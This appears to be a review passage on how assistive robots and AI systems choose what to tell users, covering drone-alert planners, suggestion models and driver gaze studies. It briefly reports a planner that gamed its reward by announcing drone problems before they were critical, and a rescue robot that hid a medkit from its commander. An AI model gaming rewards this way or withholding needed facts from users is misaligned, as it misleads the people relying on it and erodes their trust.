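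In two online studies, people looked at pictures of the robot's behaviour and imagined being the commander. Each person saw two versions. In the first study, the versions differed only in whether the robot showed the contents of the wagon. In the second, they differed only in whether it announced that rooms A to D were empty. Participants rated their workload and the effort of making a plan from 1 (very hard) to 7 (very easy).

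| Measure | Study 1: without display | Study 1: with display | Study 2: without announcement | Study 2: with announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who thought the robot was helping | 6 of 31 | 25 of 31 | 6 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| Ease of workload | 3.22 | 5.96 | 2.74 | 5.55 |
| Ease of planning | 3.45 | 6.06 | 3.55 | 5.85 |

The differences in ease were all significant. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that both revealing and hiding information reduce the load on the user. But the robot hid the same things in both versions, such as the medkit's initial location, so the studies tested only the benefit of revealing.

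The second study also shows how hiding can go wrong. The commander's goal was to find all the medkits, and there were two. The robot left one in room E and took the other away, so the commander would never learn about it. This shortens the search, but a commander who wanted every medkit because there were many casualties would be one short.

### Telling facts and suggesting actions

Buehler and Weisswange (2020), in *Theory of Mind based Communication for Human Agent Cooperation*, argue that even when a robot knows the user's goal, telling them a fact is often more useful than telling them what to do. In their example, a simulated person is walking to a goal and wrongly believes that a door on the shortest route is open. The assistant infers this when the person turns towards the door. If it says that the door is closed, the person can work out the rest of the route themselves, whereas "turn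 around" would leave them unsure whether they were wrong about the door or about where the goal is.

Their assistant predicts how each message would change the person's belief and later actions, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. Each step lowers the reward by 1 and each message by 1.5. The assistant stays silent if the person is about to see the closed door anyway. It may also withhold a true fact that would do harm. In one case, the person is wrong about where the goal is and doesn't know whether the door is open. Telling them the true location would make them check the door first, which is worse than what they would have done with the wrong belief. GOMA would give the message a higher score for this change of plan.

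Suggestions can also leave a user worse off if the user follows only some of them. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives an example with two forks. Going left at the first earns 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to the second, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. Without help, an inexperienced user goes left and earns 0.5. If they followed a suggestion to go right but ignored the next one, they would choose at random at the second fork and average zero.

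The best route is to go right twice, so an assistant that considers only the task suggests "right" both times. The user follows each suggestion with probability a and otherwise does what they would have done alone. With probability 1 − a they go left at once and earn 0.5. With probability a they reach the second fork, where they follow the next suggestion with probability a and earn an average of a × 1 + (1 − a) × 0 = a. The expected reward is therefore

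(1 − a) × 0.5 + a × a = (1 − a)/2 + a²

At a = 0.25 this is 0.4375, less than the 0.5 the user would have earned alone. The first suggestion draws them away from a safe choice towards a fork they can manage only with help, and three times out of four they ignore the help there. The suggestions do harm whenever a is between 0 and 0.5, and do the most harm at 0.25.

An assistant that knows a can avoid this. If a is below one half, it should suggest "left" at the first fork, which is the best this user can do. Dieckow and Murena prove that if the assistant knows how the user behaves, suggestions fitted this way never leave the user worse off than no help. Their method estimates this behaviour from which suggestions the user accepts. They tested it in simulations, not on people. Fitted suggestions had the greatest advantage for simulated users who rarely accepted advice, and performance suffered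 most when the assistant greatly overestimated a.

Suppose instead the assistant explains at the start what each turn at the second fork leads to. With probability a, the user takes this in and remembers it, then goes right twice and earns 1. Otherwise, they go left and earn 0.5.

| a | "Right" both times | Suggestions fitted to the user | One fact, remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
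| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fact does better because the user has to accept it only once, but the user also has to remember it. If users forget it more than half the time before the second fork and then choose at random, they would be better off without it. A user may also be more willing to accept one kind of help than the other. Amresh, Cooke and Fouse found that people adhered more to guidance that shaped their information than to explicit guidance.

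*Theory of Mind Based Assistive Communication in Complex Human Robot Cooperation* (Buehler, Adamy and Weisswange, 2021) tested helpful messages with 14 people who made sushi orders with a robot arm, pressing buttons for each action. The messages showed the correct recipe or highlighted a location, such as the robot's hand. Participants made significantly fewer errors with the messages than without them (p = 0.014). The program designed to choose the messages needed 8 seconds for each decision, but people acted about every 2 seconds, so Buehler chose the messages by the same principle. When the researchers later ran the program on the recordings, it made a similar choice for 74% of Buehler's messages and would have sent messages more often overall.

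They also used the recordings to compare facts with suggested actions, and facts prevented more errors with fewer interruptions. But this result follows partly from their assumption that a fact would prevent all the remaining errors in a sequence, while a suggestion would cover only the next one to five actions.

In *Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust*, Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes compared ways of guiding people through a search. Participants wore augmented-reality headsets and searched a grid of boxes for hidden mines while a simulated drone scanned the boxes with an unreliable sensor. The headsets showed arrows to the next box, a coloured map of where mines were likely, or both. Participants finished faster with the arrows or with both than with the map alone. They rated the combination as more trustworthy and easier to interpret,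 and with it they departed from the suggested path more often than with arrows alone. When shown only arrows, some participants trusted them too much and others mostly ignored them.

This is weaker support for giving facts than the two forks suggest, because the map alone was the slowest option. But the map showed the whole grid at once and left the user to plan a route. A single well-chosen fact, such as that the door is closed, takes much less work to use.

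### What a message costs in a medical emergency

GOMA and the grid-world assistant both apply a fixed penalty to every message. In reality, how much a message burdens people also depends on how it reaches them. In *Help or Hindrance*, Tanjim, St. George and colleagues (2025) studied this with 84 people, who worked in teams of three or four to resuscitate a dummy. A cart with six drawers of supplies told them which drawer to open and when to give the next dose of medication. A researcher standing behind the cart controlled its speech and lights.

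Each team worked under three conditions in random order. Workload was lowest when the cart named the drawer aloud and flashed its lights as a reminder to give medication. It was higher when the cart used lights for the drawers and speech for the reminders, and highest when it gave no help. The differences between all three conditions were significant.

In earlier trials, the cart said "Kindly open drawer 1", and people began rummaging through the drawers before it finished. The researchers shortened this to "Drawer 1" and numbered the drawers. People can also hear speech from anywhere in the room, but they can easily miss a light if they aren't near the cart.

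The main study compared two pairings and did not include a cart that used only speech or only lights, so it does not isolate the effect of speech. The workload scores came from questionnaires, and the researchers did not report whether teams worked faster or made fewer mistakes. The statistical tests also treated teammates as independent, although they took part in the same session, so the differences are probably less certain than they appear.

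### When the robot has the wrong goal

The medical teams followed a fixed procedure, so the person running the cart knew what they were trying to do. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) ranks robots by how much they have to work out about a person's goal and plan. At the lowest level, the robot knows both. One level up, it knows only the goal, and at the highest level nobody has told it the goal. The rescue planner takes the commander's goal as given, but GOMA has to infer the user's goal in VirtualHome.

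Mistaking one goal for another does little harm when both require the same things. A robot that confuses setting the table with loading the dishwasher will still say where the forks, plates and glasses are, though it may carry them to the wrong place. A mistake about which things the user needs is more serious. Suppose the user in the earlier example wants the salmon, but the robot assigns a 90% probability to the plate and 10% to the salmon, and expects the user to search the same four places in either case. GOMA averages the user's plan over the possible goals, so mentioning the plate is worth about 1.5 bits and mentioning the salmon only 0.02. With C at 0.5 bits, the robot will tell the user about the plate. It will mention the salmon only if it assigns at least a 53% probability to the user wanting it.

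A remark about plates at least lets the user notice the misunderstanding and correct it. If the robot says nothing, the user may assume that it doesn't know where the salmon is.

One remedy is to weigh each goal by how much is at stake. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that keeps a probability for each possible goal and minimises the expected effort of achieving the user's goal. If knowing where the salmon is would save the user 20 steps, and there is a 10% chance that they want it, telling them saves two steps on average, which justifies a remark that takes as much effort as one step.

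This still fails if the user's true goal is not on the robot's list. A user who has cut their hand needs the first-aid box, but a robot that considers only household chores gives this goal a probability of zero, which Bayesian updating can never raise.

A robot can also ask the person what they want. *PACT* (2026) describes a household robot that decides each time whether to ask or go ahead. In simulations over several days, versions that could ask generally inferred people's intentions better than those that could not. The benefit came from asking when the robot had too little information, not simply from asking more often. *Communication-Efficient Desire Alignment for Proactive Embodied Human–Agent Interaction* reduces the number of questions further by having the agent store what it learned about the user's goals in earlier conversations. Both papers used simulated people, who don't mind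 being asked, unlike the office workers who trained BusyBody.

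## Drone alerts

GOMA subtracts the same penalty for every remark, whether it is one word or ten. This is reasonable in a kitchen, where little changes while the robot is talking. But an operator who oversees four drones may face a second emergency before the assistant has finished describing the first. *Planning Ahead with RSA* (Das, Duff and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant designed for this situation. It chooses which problems to mention, in what order and in how many words, and it plans several messages ahead.

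The operator has 24 values to watch, six for each drone: battery, altitude, wind speed, rotor condition, distance, and whether it is in a no-fly zone. A property becomes critical when its value enters a danger range, such as a battery charge of 15% or less. The assistant can name both the drone and the property, as in "drone 4 battery", which takes three time steps. It can also name only one of them (two steps), beep (one step), or stay silent. It can't start another message until the current one is over.

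A short message saves time only if the operator can work out what it refers to, so the assistant needs a way to predict whether the operator can.

### How a listener completes a message

Das and colleagues use the Rational Speech Act model, a theory of how people understand more than the literal meaning of words. In this model, a speaker chooses words by predicting how a listener will interpret them, and the listener interprets them by considering why the speaker chose them.

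Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, give an example with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of these in mind and says "blue". The literal meaning leaves the two blue objects equally likely. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object. In the model, such a speaker says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third, because "circle" is twice as likely to lead a literal listener to the right object. A speaker who meant the blue square would say "blue" or "square" equally often, since each fits two objects. By Bayes' rule, a listener who knows this concludes

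P(blue square | "blue") = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6

By the same reasoning, someone using the guide for the visually impaired could hear "a plant" and conclude that no better landmark was in view.

The drone version has a simpler listener. It consists of three layers:

- A literal speaker picks at random from the messages that fit the problem.
- A listener works out which problem this speaker probably meant, given what the listener already expects.
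- The assistant predicts the listener's interpretation and chooses its messages accordingly.

The listener again uses Bayes' rule. Four messages fit each property: its full name, its drone, its type and a beep. The literal speaker uses each a quarter of the time, so a message is equally probable for every property it fits. The listener therefore takes their existing expectations and discards the properties that the message rules out. Suppose the assistant wants to draw attention to drone 3's battery. One operator has no particular expectations, and another thinks this battery is nine times as likely to be the problem as any other property.

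| Message | Steps | Probability of the right property, no expectations | Probability of the right property, battery expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Drone 3 battery" | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| "Battery" | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Beep | 1 | 0.04 | 0.28 |

This listener would not solve the puzzle of the blue square, because a literal speaker says "blue" half the time for either blue object. That may make the model more realistic. A well-known 2012 study found a correlation of 0.99 between the original model and people's answers in such games. But in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) point out that only about 17% of the study's trials were puzzles of this kind. In their own three experiments, a model that used only literal meaning and prior expectations predicted listeners' answers as well as the original model did. The drone assistant assumes much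 the same simple listener, so operators need to use what they know, but they don't need to work out why it chose one message over another.

### From attention to belief

The assistant treats the listener's probability for each property as the attention, a, that the operator gives it. It then predicts the operator's new belief about the property's value:

new b(v) = a × (1 if v is the true value, otherwise 0) + (1 − a) × b(v)

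With full attention, the operator learns the true value. With none, they keep their old belief. Suppose a battery has fallen to 10%, and the operator gives this value a probability of 0.2. A full alert that draws an attention of 0.9 raises the probability to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, but takes three steps. A beep that draws 0.4 raises it to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 in one step. (The assistant's own model gives a fully named property an attention of 1, so the 0.9 here allows for a slightly distracted operator.)

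The reward at each step is the sum of the probabilities the operator gives to the true values of all properties that are critical at that moment. Beliefs about healthy properties do not affect the reward. The assistant tries to maximise the total reward over seven steps.

Now suppose two properties, A and B, are critical and their values don't change. The operator assigns a probability of 0.2 to the true value of each. The operator already suspects both, so a beep draws an attention of 0.4 to each. In the formulas, a full alert takes effect in its first step, and beliefs then stay the same until the alert ends.

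| Choice for three steps | Reward from A | Reward from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full alert about A | 0.92 + 0.92 + 0.92 = 2.76 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.60 | 3.36 |
| Three beeps | 0.52 + 0.71 + 0.83 = 2.06 | 2.06 | 4.12 |

The beeps score higher over three steps, although the full alert leads 1.12 to 1.04 after the first. If A were the only problem, the full alert would score higher, 2.76 to 2.06.

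An assistant that looks only one step ahead, as in assistive state estimation, therefore has no reason to be brief. The operator's attention adds up to 1 across all properties, so a vague message splits among several properties the attention that a full alert would direct to one. In a single step, a vague message can never do better than a full alert about the critical property the operator knows least about.

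Speakers in Rational Speech Act models usually subtract a fixed penalty for longer messages. An appendix to the 2025 preprint of *Planning Ahead with RSA* explains that the drone assistant doesn't, because rewards varied too much between trials for any fixed penalty to be on the right scale. Instead, the assistant gives up whatever else it could have said in the time a long message takes. It loses nothing if no other problem needs attention, but it may miss the chance to give another alert if several do.

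### Planning the whole sequence

To find the best plan, the assistant lists every sequence of messages that fits into seven steps, predicts the operator's beliefs after each message, and picks the sequence with the highest total reward. With 24 full names, 10 partial ones, a beep and silence, there are about 42,000 sequences. Each extra step multiplies that number by about five, so planning 14 steps would require comparing about three billion.

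Das and colleagues ran 800 simulated trials. Each had two to four critical properties, which became critical up to three steps apart. The chance that the simulated operator already had the right belief about a critical property ranged from 10% to 80%. To separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of knowing the user, they compared four versions of the assistant:

| | Assumes every operator has the same expectations | Uses this operator's beliefs |
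|---|---|---|
| Chooses one message at a time | Baseline | Baseline + beliefs |
| Plans the whole sequence | Baseline + planning | Full version |

The full version had the highest total reward. In a regression on that reward, planning had a coefficient of 0.31 and knowledge of the operator's beliefs 0.22. Combining them added 0.05 (p = 0.019), so most of the gain came from the two abilities separately. The full version's advantage was greatest when many problems were close together.

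The extra gain from the combination makes sense. An assistant that plans but has no model of the operator can account for limited time, but can't predict which brief messages the operator would understand. One that models the operator's beliefs but doesn't plan could predict that "battery" would be enough, but it doesn't count the saved step as a benefit. It can still use the beliefs to choose what to mention, and in the simulations it raised unexpected problems sooner than the version that only planned.

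### A short alert and an early warning

In one of the trials, scenario A, the operator expects the first two of four problems.

| Step | New problem | Baseline | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Silence | Silence |
| 2 | Drone 2 distance | "Drone 2 distance" | Beep |
| 3 | Drone 3 altitude | Still speaking | "Altitude" |
| 4 | Drone 3 distance | Still speaking | Still speaking |
| 5 | Drone 4 no-fly zone | "Drone 3 altitude" | "Drone 3 distance" |
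| 6 and 7 | None | Still speaking | Still speaking |
| Total reward | | 9.65 | 12.29 |

The baseline spends all its time on the two problems the operator expects. The full version deals with these in three steps, using a beep and a single word, and still has time to describe an unexpected problem in full, but it never mentions drone 4. If every problem lasts until the end, an operator with perfect knowledge would earn 18, and even the better plan falls well short of that.

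In scenario B, four problems arise at once.

| Step | New problems | Baseline | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Silence | "Drone 4 altitude" |
| 2 | None | Silence | Still speaking |
| 3 | Drone 1 wind speed, drone 1 distance, drone 3 no-fly zone, drone 4 altitude | "Drone 1 wind speed" | Still speaking |
| 4 | None | Still speaking | "Drone 3 no-fly zone" |
| 5 | None | Still speaking | Still speaking |
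| 6 | None | "Distance" | Still speaking |
| 7 | None | Still speaking | Beep |
| Total reward | | 5.29 | 11.24 |

Nothing is critical in the first two steps, so the baseline would get no reward for speaking and stays silent. The full version uses this time to warn the operator about drone 4, whose altitude is approaching the danger range. This leaves room for a second full alert. The final beep is also more likely to be useful, because the operator now has a better idea of what to expect.

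Das and colleagues count early warnings as a strength, but the preprint's appendix describes an earlier concern about them. When they rewarded the assistant for how much each message improved the operator's beliefs, it exploited the reward by announcing problems before they were critical. They rejected that reward as a threat to truthfulness and to operators' trust. "Drone 4 altitude" at step 1 raises the same concern if the operator takes it to mean that the altitude is already critical. The assistant has no phrase such as "drone 4 altitude soon," which would avoid this.

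### What the simulations take for granted

No people took part in these trials. The simulated operators interpreted every message as the assistant's formulas predicted, so the higher rewards show that the planner is good at maximising its own objective. The assistant also had exact information about what each operator believed at the start. Suppose instead that it assumes an operator expects trouble with drone 3's battery, but the operator missed that part of the briefing. It predicts that the word "battery" will draw an attention of 0.75 and raise the operator's belief from 0.2 to 0.8. The word actually draws an attention of 0.25 and raises the belief to 0.4, but the assistant will have moved on to another problem because of its prediction.

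It also had correct forecasts of which properties would become critical and when. If its forecasts were right only half the time, half of its early warnings would be false alarms. Each false alarm would take three steps, during which it could send no other message, and repeated false alarms might lead operators to ignore it.

Das and colleagues wrote the vocabulary by hand, which is practical for 24 properties but less so for the number a hospital or power grid would need. The reward also treats all critical properties alike, whether a battery is slowly running down or a rotor has just stopped, so the researchers suggest adding levels of urgency. The exhaustive search is another obstacle to live use. They ran about 40 computing jobs at a time, each with at least 30 processor cores and 640 gigabytes of memory, although this was for the whole set of simulations, not for one operator. As an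 alternative that needs less computation, they propose Monte Carlo tree search, which the rescue robot's planner uses.

### The planner with real operators

In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 people watch the four drones on a screen and click on any value that became critical. They measured whether participants understood the incomplete messages, noticed more problems in time, and formed more accurate beliefs, since the planner is meant to improve beliefs.

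Before each of 20 scenes, participants received a briefing on some of the coming problems. It covered roughly three quarters of them in half the scenes and 30% in the rest. One group then heard alerts from the planner, and the other heard a plain reporter that named problems in full, in the order they arose, until time ran out. Full alerts lasted 2.8 seconds on average and partial ones 1.7.

| Problems that participants detected | Planner | Plain reporter |
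|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Briefing covered most problems | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Briefing covered few problems | 86.0% | 74.5% |

The difference was significant overall and after a sparse briefing, but not after a full briefing. The researchers had predicted the opposite. In the simulations, knowing the operator's beliefs had helped most when the operator was already well informed. The two levels of briefing came with different scenes, which may explain part of the reversal.

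Participants understood the partial alerts well. Their first click after one was correct 92.7% of the time, whereas someone going by the words alone would have been right 29% of the time. By the end of the scene, they had clicked on a problem that fitted the alert in 95.3% of cases, compared with 97.9% for the planner's full alerts. This measure favors vague alerts, because the alert "battery" counts as understood even if two batteries are critical and the participant finds only one. When an alert fitted two problems, participants found both 70% of the time.

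They also responded to partial alerts about half a second faster, measured from the start of the message. Measured from the end, they were 0.6 seconds slower, so they needed time to work out the missing part, but less than the assistant would have taken to say it. They did not report significantly more mental demand or frustration than the other group, though one participant objected that "only partly providing an answer slowed me down".

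However, the gain in detection probably came more from the planner's choice of what to mention than from its brevity. In the published schedules for the sparsely briefed scenes, where the planner helped most, only 6 of its 23 spoken alerts were partial. Seven of the ten scenes had no partial alerts, and all 14 spoken alerts in those seven named a problem that the briefing had left out. A much simpler assistant that skipped the briefed problems and named the others in order would have given much the same alerts. In the well-briefed scenes, 15 of the planner's 26 spoken alerts were partial, and the gain was small and uncertain.

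The planner's timing also helped participants detect problems. It alerted them to 83% of the problems that arose in the fourth and fifth steps, while the plain reporter had always run out of time by then. Participants detected 89.5% of these late problems with the planner and 47.3% with the reporter.

The planner had no reliable effect on beliefs. After each scene, participants marked which properties they thought had been critical, and their answers were about equally accurate in both groups. Some said they forgot each problem as soon as the next one came up. They may have believed the right thing long enough to click, which was all the task required. An operator who has to brief a colleague at the end of a shift needs to remember more. Asking about a problem immediately after the click, and again at the end, would show whether people forget it or never form a clear belief.

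The experiment gave the planner little chance to make its most likely error, which is a wrong estimate of what the person knows. The researchers controlled what participants had been told, and participants remembered the briefing in about nine trials out of ten. The researchers also fixed the alerts for each scene in advance, so the planner did not have to infer anything from clicks or eye movements. Das, Demberg and Feit propose varying the accuracy of this estimate to find the point at which people can no longer work out partial alerts. Such a test should include the simpler assistant that skips briefed problems, to measure what brevity adds. It should also include more early warnings, some of them false, because only one alert in the 20 scenes began before the problem it referred to.

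## Highlighting objects for drivers

The drone operators heard about a problem and then had to find it on a screen. A car can show the driver where to look by drawing a box around a pedestrian in the driver's view. An assistant designed to assume that its user absorbs whatever it shows will then treat the driver as aware of the pedestrian. Experiments can test this assumption by comparing what the display showed with what the driver can report a moment later.

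### Testing awareness by stopping the simulation

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley devised for aviation, is the standard way to pause a task and question the operator. In driving studies, the researcher hides the vehicles and pedestrians during the pause and asks where they were. Participants don't know when the pause will come, so they can't prepare for the questions. The researcher can also check the answers against the actual positions. People's ratings of their own awareness can't be checked this way, and someone who never saw a cyclist can't know they missed one.

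A driver who answers wrongly may never have noticed the car, or may have noticed it and forgotten it before answering. SAGAT also shows what the driver knew at the pause, but not when they first noticed it. It requires a simulation that can stop, and *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to look for signs of awareness in brain activity instead. Another method asks people questions while the task continues and times their replies, but a question about a pedestrian may prompt the driver to look for one. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compares the two methods.

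People with higher measured awareness tend to perform better, but the link is weak. Bakdash and five colleagues (2021) pooled 678 effects from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, which means that awareness accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for individual effects was −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a positive association, which it describes as moderate. The link may be weak partly because the tests count important and unimportant facts equally. For example, a driver who sees a child running into the road but misses four parked cars will get a low score despite driving well.

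### Boxes around cars and pedestrians

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness*, put 20 drivers in a simulator with three large screens. The car drove itself by replaying a recording of an expert driver, and the participants had to monitor it and brake if it did something dangerous. At each test intersection, the car stopped and waited for others to pass. At some intersections, boxes appeared around the road users whose paths would cross the car's, red for pedestrians and blue for cars.

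Each participant completed one route in light traffic, with about five road users at each intersection, and one in dense traffic, with about ten. Each type of intersection came up twice on a route. At one, the simulation paused before any highlighting, and at the other it paused one second later in the scene. Participants then said which regions of the emptied scene had contained pedestrians or cars. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

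Drivers answered correctly for 60% of the highlighted objects and 52% of the others, a difference that was not significant (p = .14). The published figures imply about 160 answers in each condition, which gives a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 19. Highlighting could therefore have done slight harm, had no effect or brought a useful benefit. The time drivers spent looking at an object correlated only weakly with a correct answer (r = .12).

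The average conceals large differences between objects:

| Object | Traffic | Correct answers with a box | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing straight ahead, on the far side | Light | More | < .0001 |
| Car on the far right | Light | More | .02 |
| Two cars in the centre of the view | Dense | Fewer | .02 |

The pedestrian was also the only object that drivers looked at for significantly longer when it had a box. Gao and colleagues suggest that the pedestrian was easy to overlook, while the central cars were already conspicuous and the boxes around them only added to a busy driver's load.

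The result for the pedestrian is much more secure than the others. Testing eight target objects at two traffic densities gave 16 comparisons, each with only about ten drivers per condition. A standard correction for that many comparisons lowers the threshold for significance from .05 to about .003, and the result for the pedestrian meets it but the results for the cars don't. The harm in dense traffic is more a reason for another experiment than an established effect.

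The scoring may also overstate how much the boxes helped. It covered only regions that contained a target, so if the boxes made drivers more willing to guess, their scores would have risen even if they noticed no more. On the other hand, the drivers had the boxes for only about a second. Earlier studies that Gao and colleagues review did find that highlighting improved average awareness.

### From a gaze to an object

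If boxes help mainly with things the driver would have missed, the assistant needs to track what the driver has already noticed. *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) argues for using the driver's gaze to do this. The car would warn the driver about a pedestrian they haven't noticed, but not about one they are already watching. This matters because redundant warnings lead some drivers to turn warning systems off.

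The first step is to work out what the driver is looking at. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding*, do this with two ordinary cameras, one facing the driver and one facing the road. Their system:

1. estimates the direction of gaze from the driver's face and the angle of the head
2. divides the picture of the road into separate cars, people and signs, and regions such as road and sky
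3. converts the gaze direction into a point on that picture, after calibration
4. chooses an object near the point, weighing its distance against how much drivers tend to look at objects of that kind.

In the laboratory, the system identified the right target 96.3% of the time. On recordings of real driving, it was right for 81% of frames in which the driver was looking at a car, 64% for pedestrians and 47% for traffic lights and signs. The figures for pedestrians and for lights and signs each come from only about a hundred frames. Distant signs and lights occupy few pixels, so a small error in estimating the driver's gaze places it on something else.

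The system needs the weighting in step 4 to recognise small objects. When it used only the distance to an object's edge, it was right for 3% of traffic lights and 28% of pedestrians. But the weighting also makes the system more likely to register a driver as looking at a pedestrian when they are looking at the road nearby. An assistant that relied on this would withhold a warning the driver needed. In the real-driving recordings, the system misclassified about 6,900 frames in which the driver was looking at the road, and correctly identified about 6,000 in which the driver was looking at cars, people, bicycles, lights or signs. The number of misclassified frames is large enough to matter, although some may have been assigned to harmless categories such as the pavement.

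### Looking without noticing

Even perfect gaze tracking would not reveal what the driver knows. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) describes how people miss things in plain sight when their attention is on another activity. In a typical "looked but failed to see" error, a term from traffic research, a driver looks towards an approaching motorcycle and still pulls out in front of it. Drivers have also missed changes to traffic signs after being told to look for them.

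Drivers can also notice things without looking directly at them. Peripheral vision is good at detecting motion, and experienced drivers can stay in their lane using it alone. A driver may know from peripheral vision that a group of people is waiting at the kerb, but might not be able to tell the people apart.

de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard (2025), in *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS*, measured such failures on a closed test road. Their 24 participants followed another car while reading text messages aloud from a head-up display, which projects an image into the driver's view of the road. They also had to call out when they saw the other car's brake light, a child-sized mannequin or a small wooden target. They completely missed 42 of 576 events. Gaze data existed for 38 of these, and in 33 the driver's gaze had rested on the thing they missed. In 29 of the 33, it was the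 brake light. Nobody completely missed the child.

The text lay over the view of the brake light, and an eye tracker records the direction of a driver's gaze but not its distance, so some drivers may have been reading a message that appeared three metres away, in line with a car 150 metres ahead. This makes little difference to an assistant, because the gaze record would be the same. The 33 cases are 6% of all events, so the experiment does not show that drivers usually fail to see what they look at. It also tested unrelated text, whereas two studies the researchers cite found that drivers were less likely to miss hazards with boxes around them.

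### Predicting what the driver knows

Since gaze alone is unreliable, Zhu, Misu and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism*, combined it with other clues. They used SAGAT answers from 44 people about 28 objects, 1,232 answers in all, and tried to predict each one from the ten seconds before the pause. The simplest rule counted an object as noticed if the driver's gaze had stayed within 2.5 degrees of it for more than 120 milliseconds. The researchers then built a more elaborate model in stages:

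| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always "not noticed" | 55.8% |
| Simple gaze rule | 54.9% |
| Gaze distance and the object's position and size | 62.0% |
| Adding properties such as contrast, movement and relevance to the car's path | 69.9% |
| Adding central and peripheral vision | 71.5% |
| Adding short-term memory | 72.4% |

For vision, the model recorded how long ago, and for how long, the object had been within each of four distances from the centre of gaze, from 2.5 to 15 degrees. For memory, it ranked the objects in a scene by how likely the driver was to have noticed them, and calculated

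memory score = tanh(rank − 7)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, most steeply around zero. The sixth object scores −0.76 and the eighth 0.76, so the model can treat objects beyond the seventh as probably forgotten. The evidence for this step is slight. The step added 0.9 percentage points on one measure of performance but lowered another, the area under the ROC curve, from 0.768 to 0.762. The scenes had only 7.5 objects on average, so a limit of seven often excluded few objects.

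The largest gain came from the properties of the objects, which are the same for every driver, so the model may have learned mostly which objects people tend to notice. *Measuring and Predicting Driver Situation Awareness* (2024) also suggests this, because attention estimated from video of the road alone predicted awareness about as well as eye tracking did. Knowing what people tend to notice would be enough to decide to highlight a pedestrian in dark clothes, but not to detect that a particular driver has been daydreaming.

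*Modeling Drivers' Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance* (Biswas, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) avoided the pauses. Its 20 participants drove in virtual reality, and as soon as they noticed a vehicle or pedestrian, they pressed the button that matched its type and direction. This method records when awareness begins, though the extra task could change how people watch the road. It also treats an object as known from then on, so it cannot detect when a driver forgets one.

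A neural network given the objects' positions and ten seconds of gaze data correctly predicted whether a driver had noticed an object 72.3% of the time, for drivers who were not in its training data. Counting an object as noticed whenever the driver's gaze had landed on it was right only 46.9% of the time, worse than always answering "not noticed" (53.0%).

Out of 100 objects, the driver would have missed about 53. The network would flag 41 of those and fail to flag the other 12, and it would also flag 15 that the driver had noticed. Compared with warning about everything, it removes 32 redundant warnings and loses 12 useful ones. That trade is worthwhile only if a lost warning does less than 2.7 times as much harm as a redundant one. A lost warning about a pedestrian in the car's path surely does more harm than that, so an assistant should stay silent about dangerous objects only when it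 is much surer that the driver has noticed them.

In *Eye Gaze for Intelligent Driving*, Biswas (2024) combined the network with a measure of how much each object affects the car's planned movement, to pick out important objects the driver had missed. The demonstration used replayed simulated drives, so it does not show how drivers would respond to the alerts.

### If the user may not absorb a fact

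The drone assistant's attention weight a, the share of the user's belief that moves to the truth, gives a rough way to express how much the boxes achieved. Without a box, 52% of answers were correct. If every driver had absorbed every box, the figure would have been 100%, but it was 60%:

0.60 = a + (1 − a) × 0.52, so a ≈ 0.17

The experiment's results are consistent with any value from zero to about 0.4. Assistive state estimation in effect sets a to 1 for any object that its user model predicts the user can interpret.

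If a were equally low for all objects, the assistant would mainly overestimate its own usefulness. The differences between objects can also make it choose the wrong one. Suppose a driver gives a probability of 0.2 to there being a car ahead and 0.4 to there being a pedestrian on the far side. Both are there, and the assistant can highlight one. The values of a here are invented, but follow the pattern in the experiment:

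| Object | Error removed if fully absorbed | a | Belief after the box | Error actually removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2.3 bits | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.3 bits |
| Pedestrian | 1.3 bits | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.9 bits |

An assistant that assumes the driver fully absorbs whatever it highlights will highlight the car once. Like the household robot after each remark, it will then have no reason to repeat itself.

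An assistant can check where the driver looks next, but that is only partial evidence that they have registered a hazard. *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (2025) proposes using a series of visual cues to lead a driver's eyes to a hazard when they have to take over from an automated car. The proposal draws on an augmented-reality system whose markers updated once the wearer looked at them. A driver could follow every marker and still not register the hazard. Slowing down would be better evidence that they had, but the assistant may not have time to wait for it.

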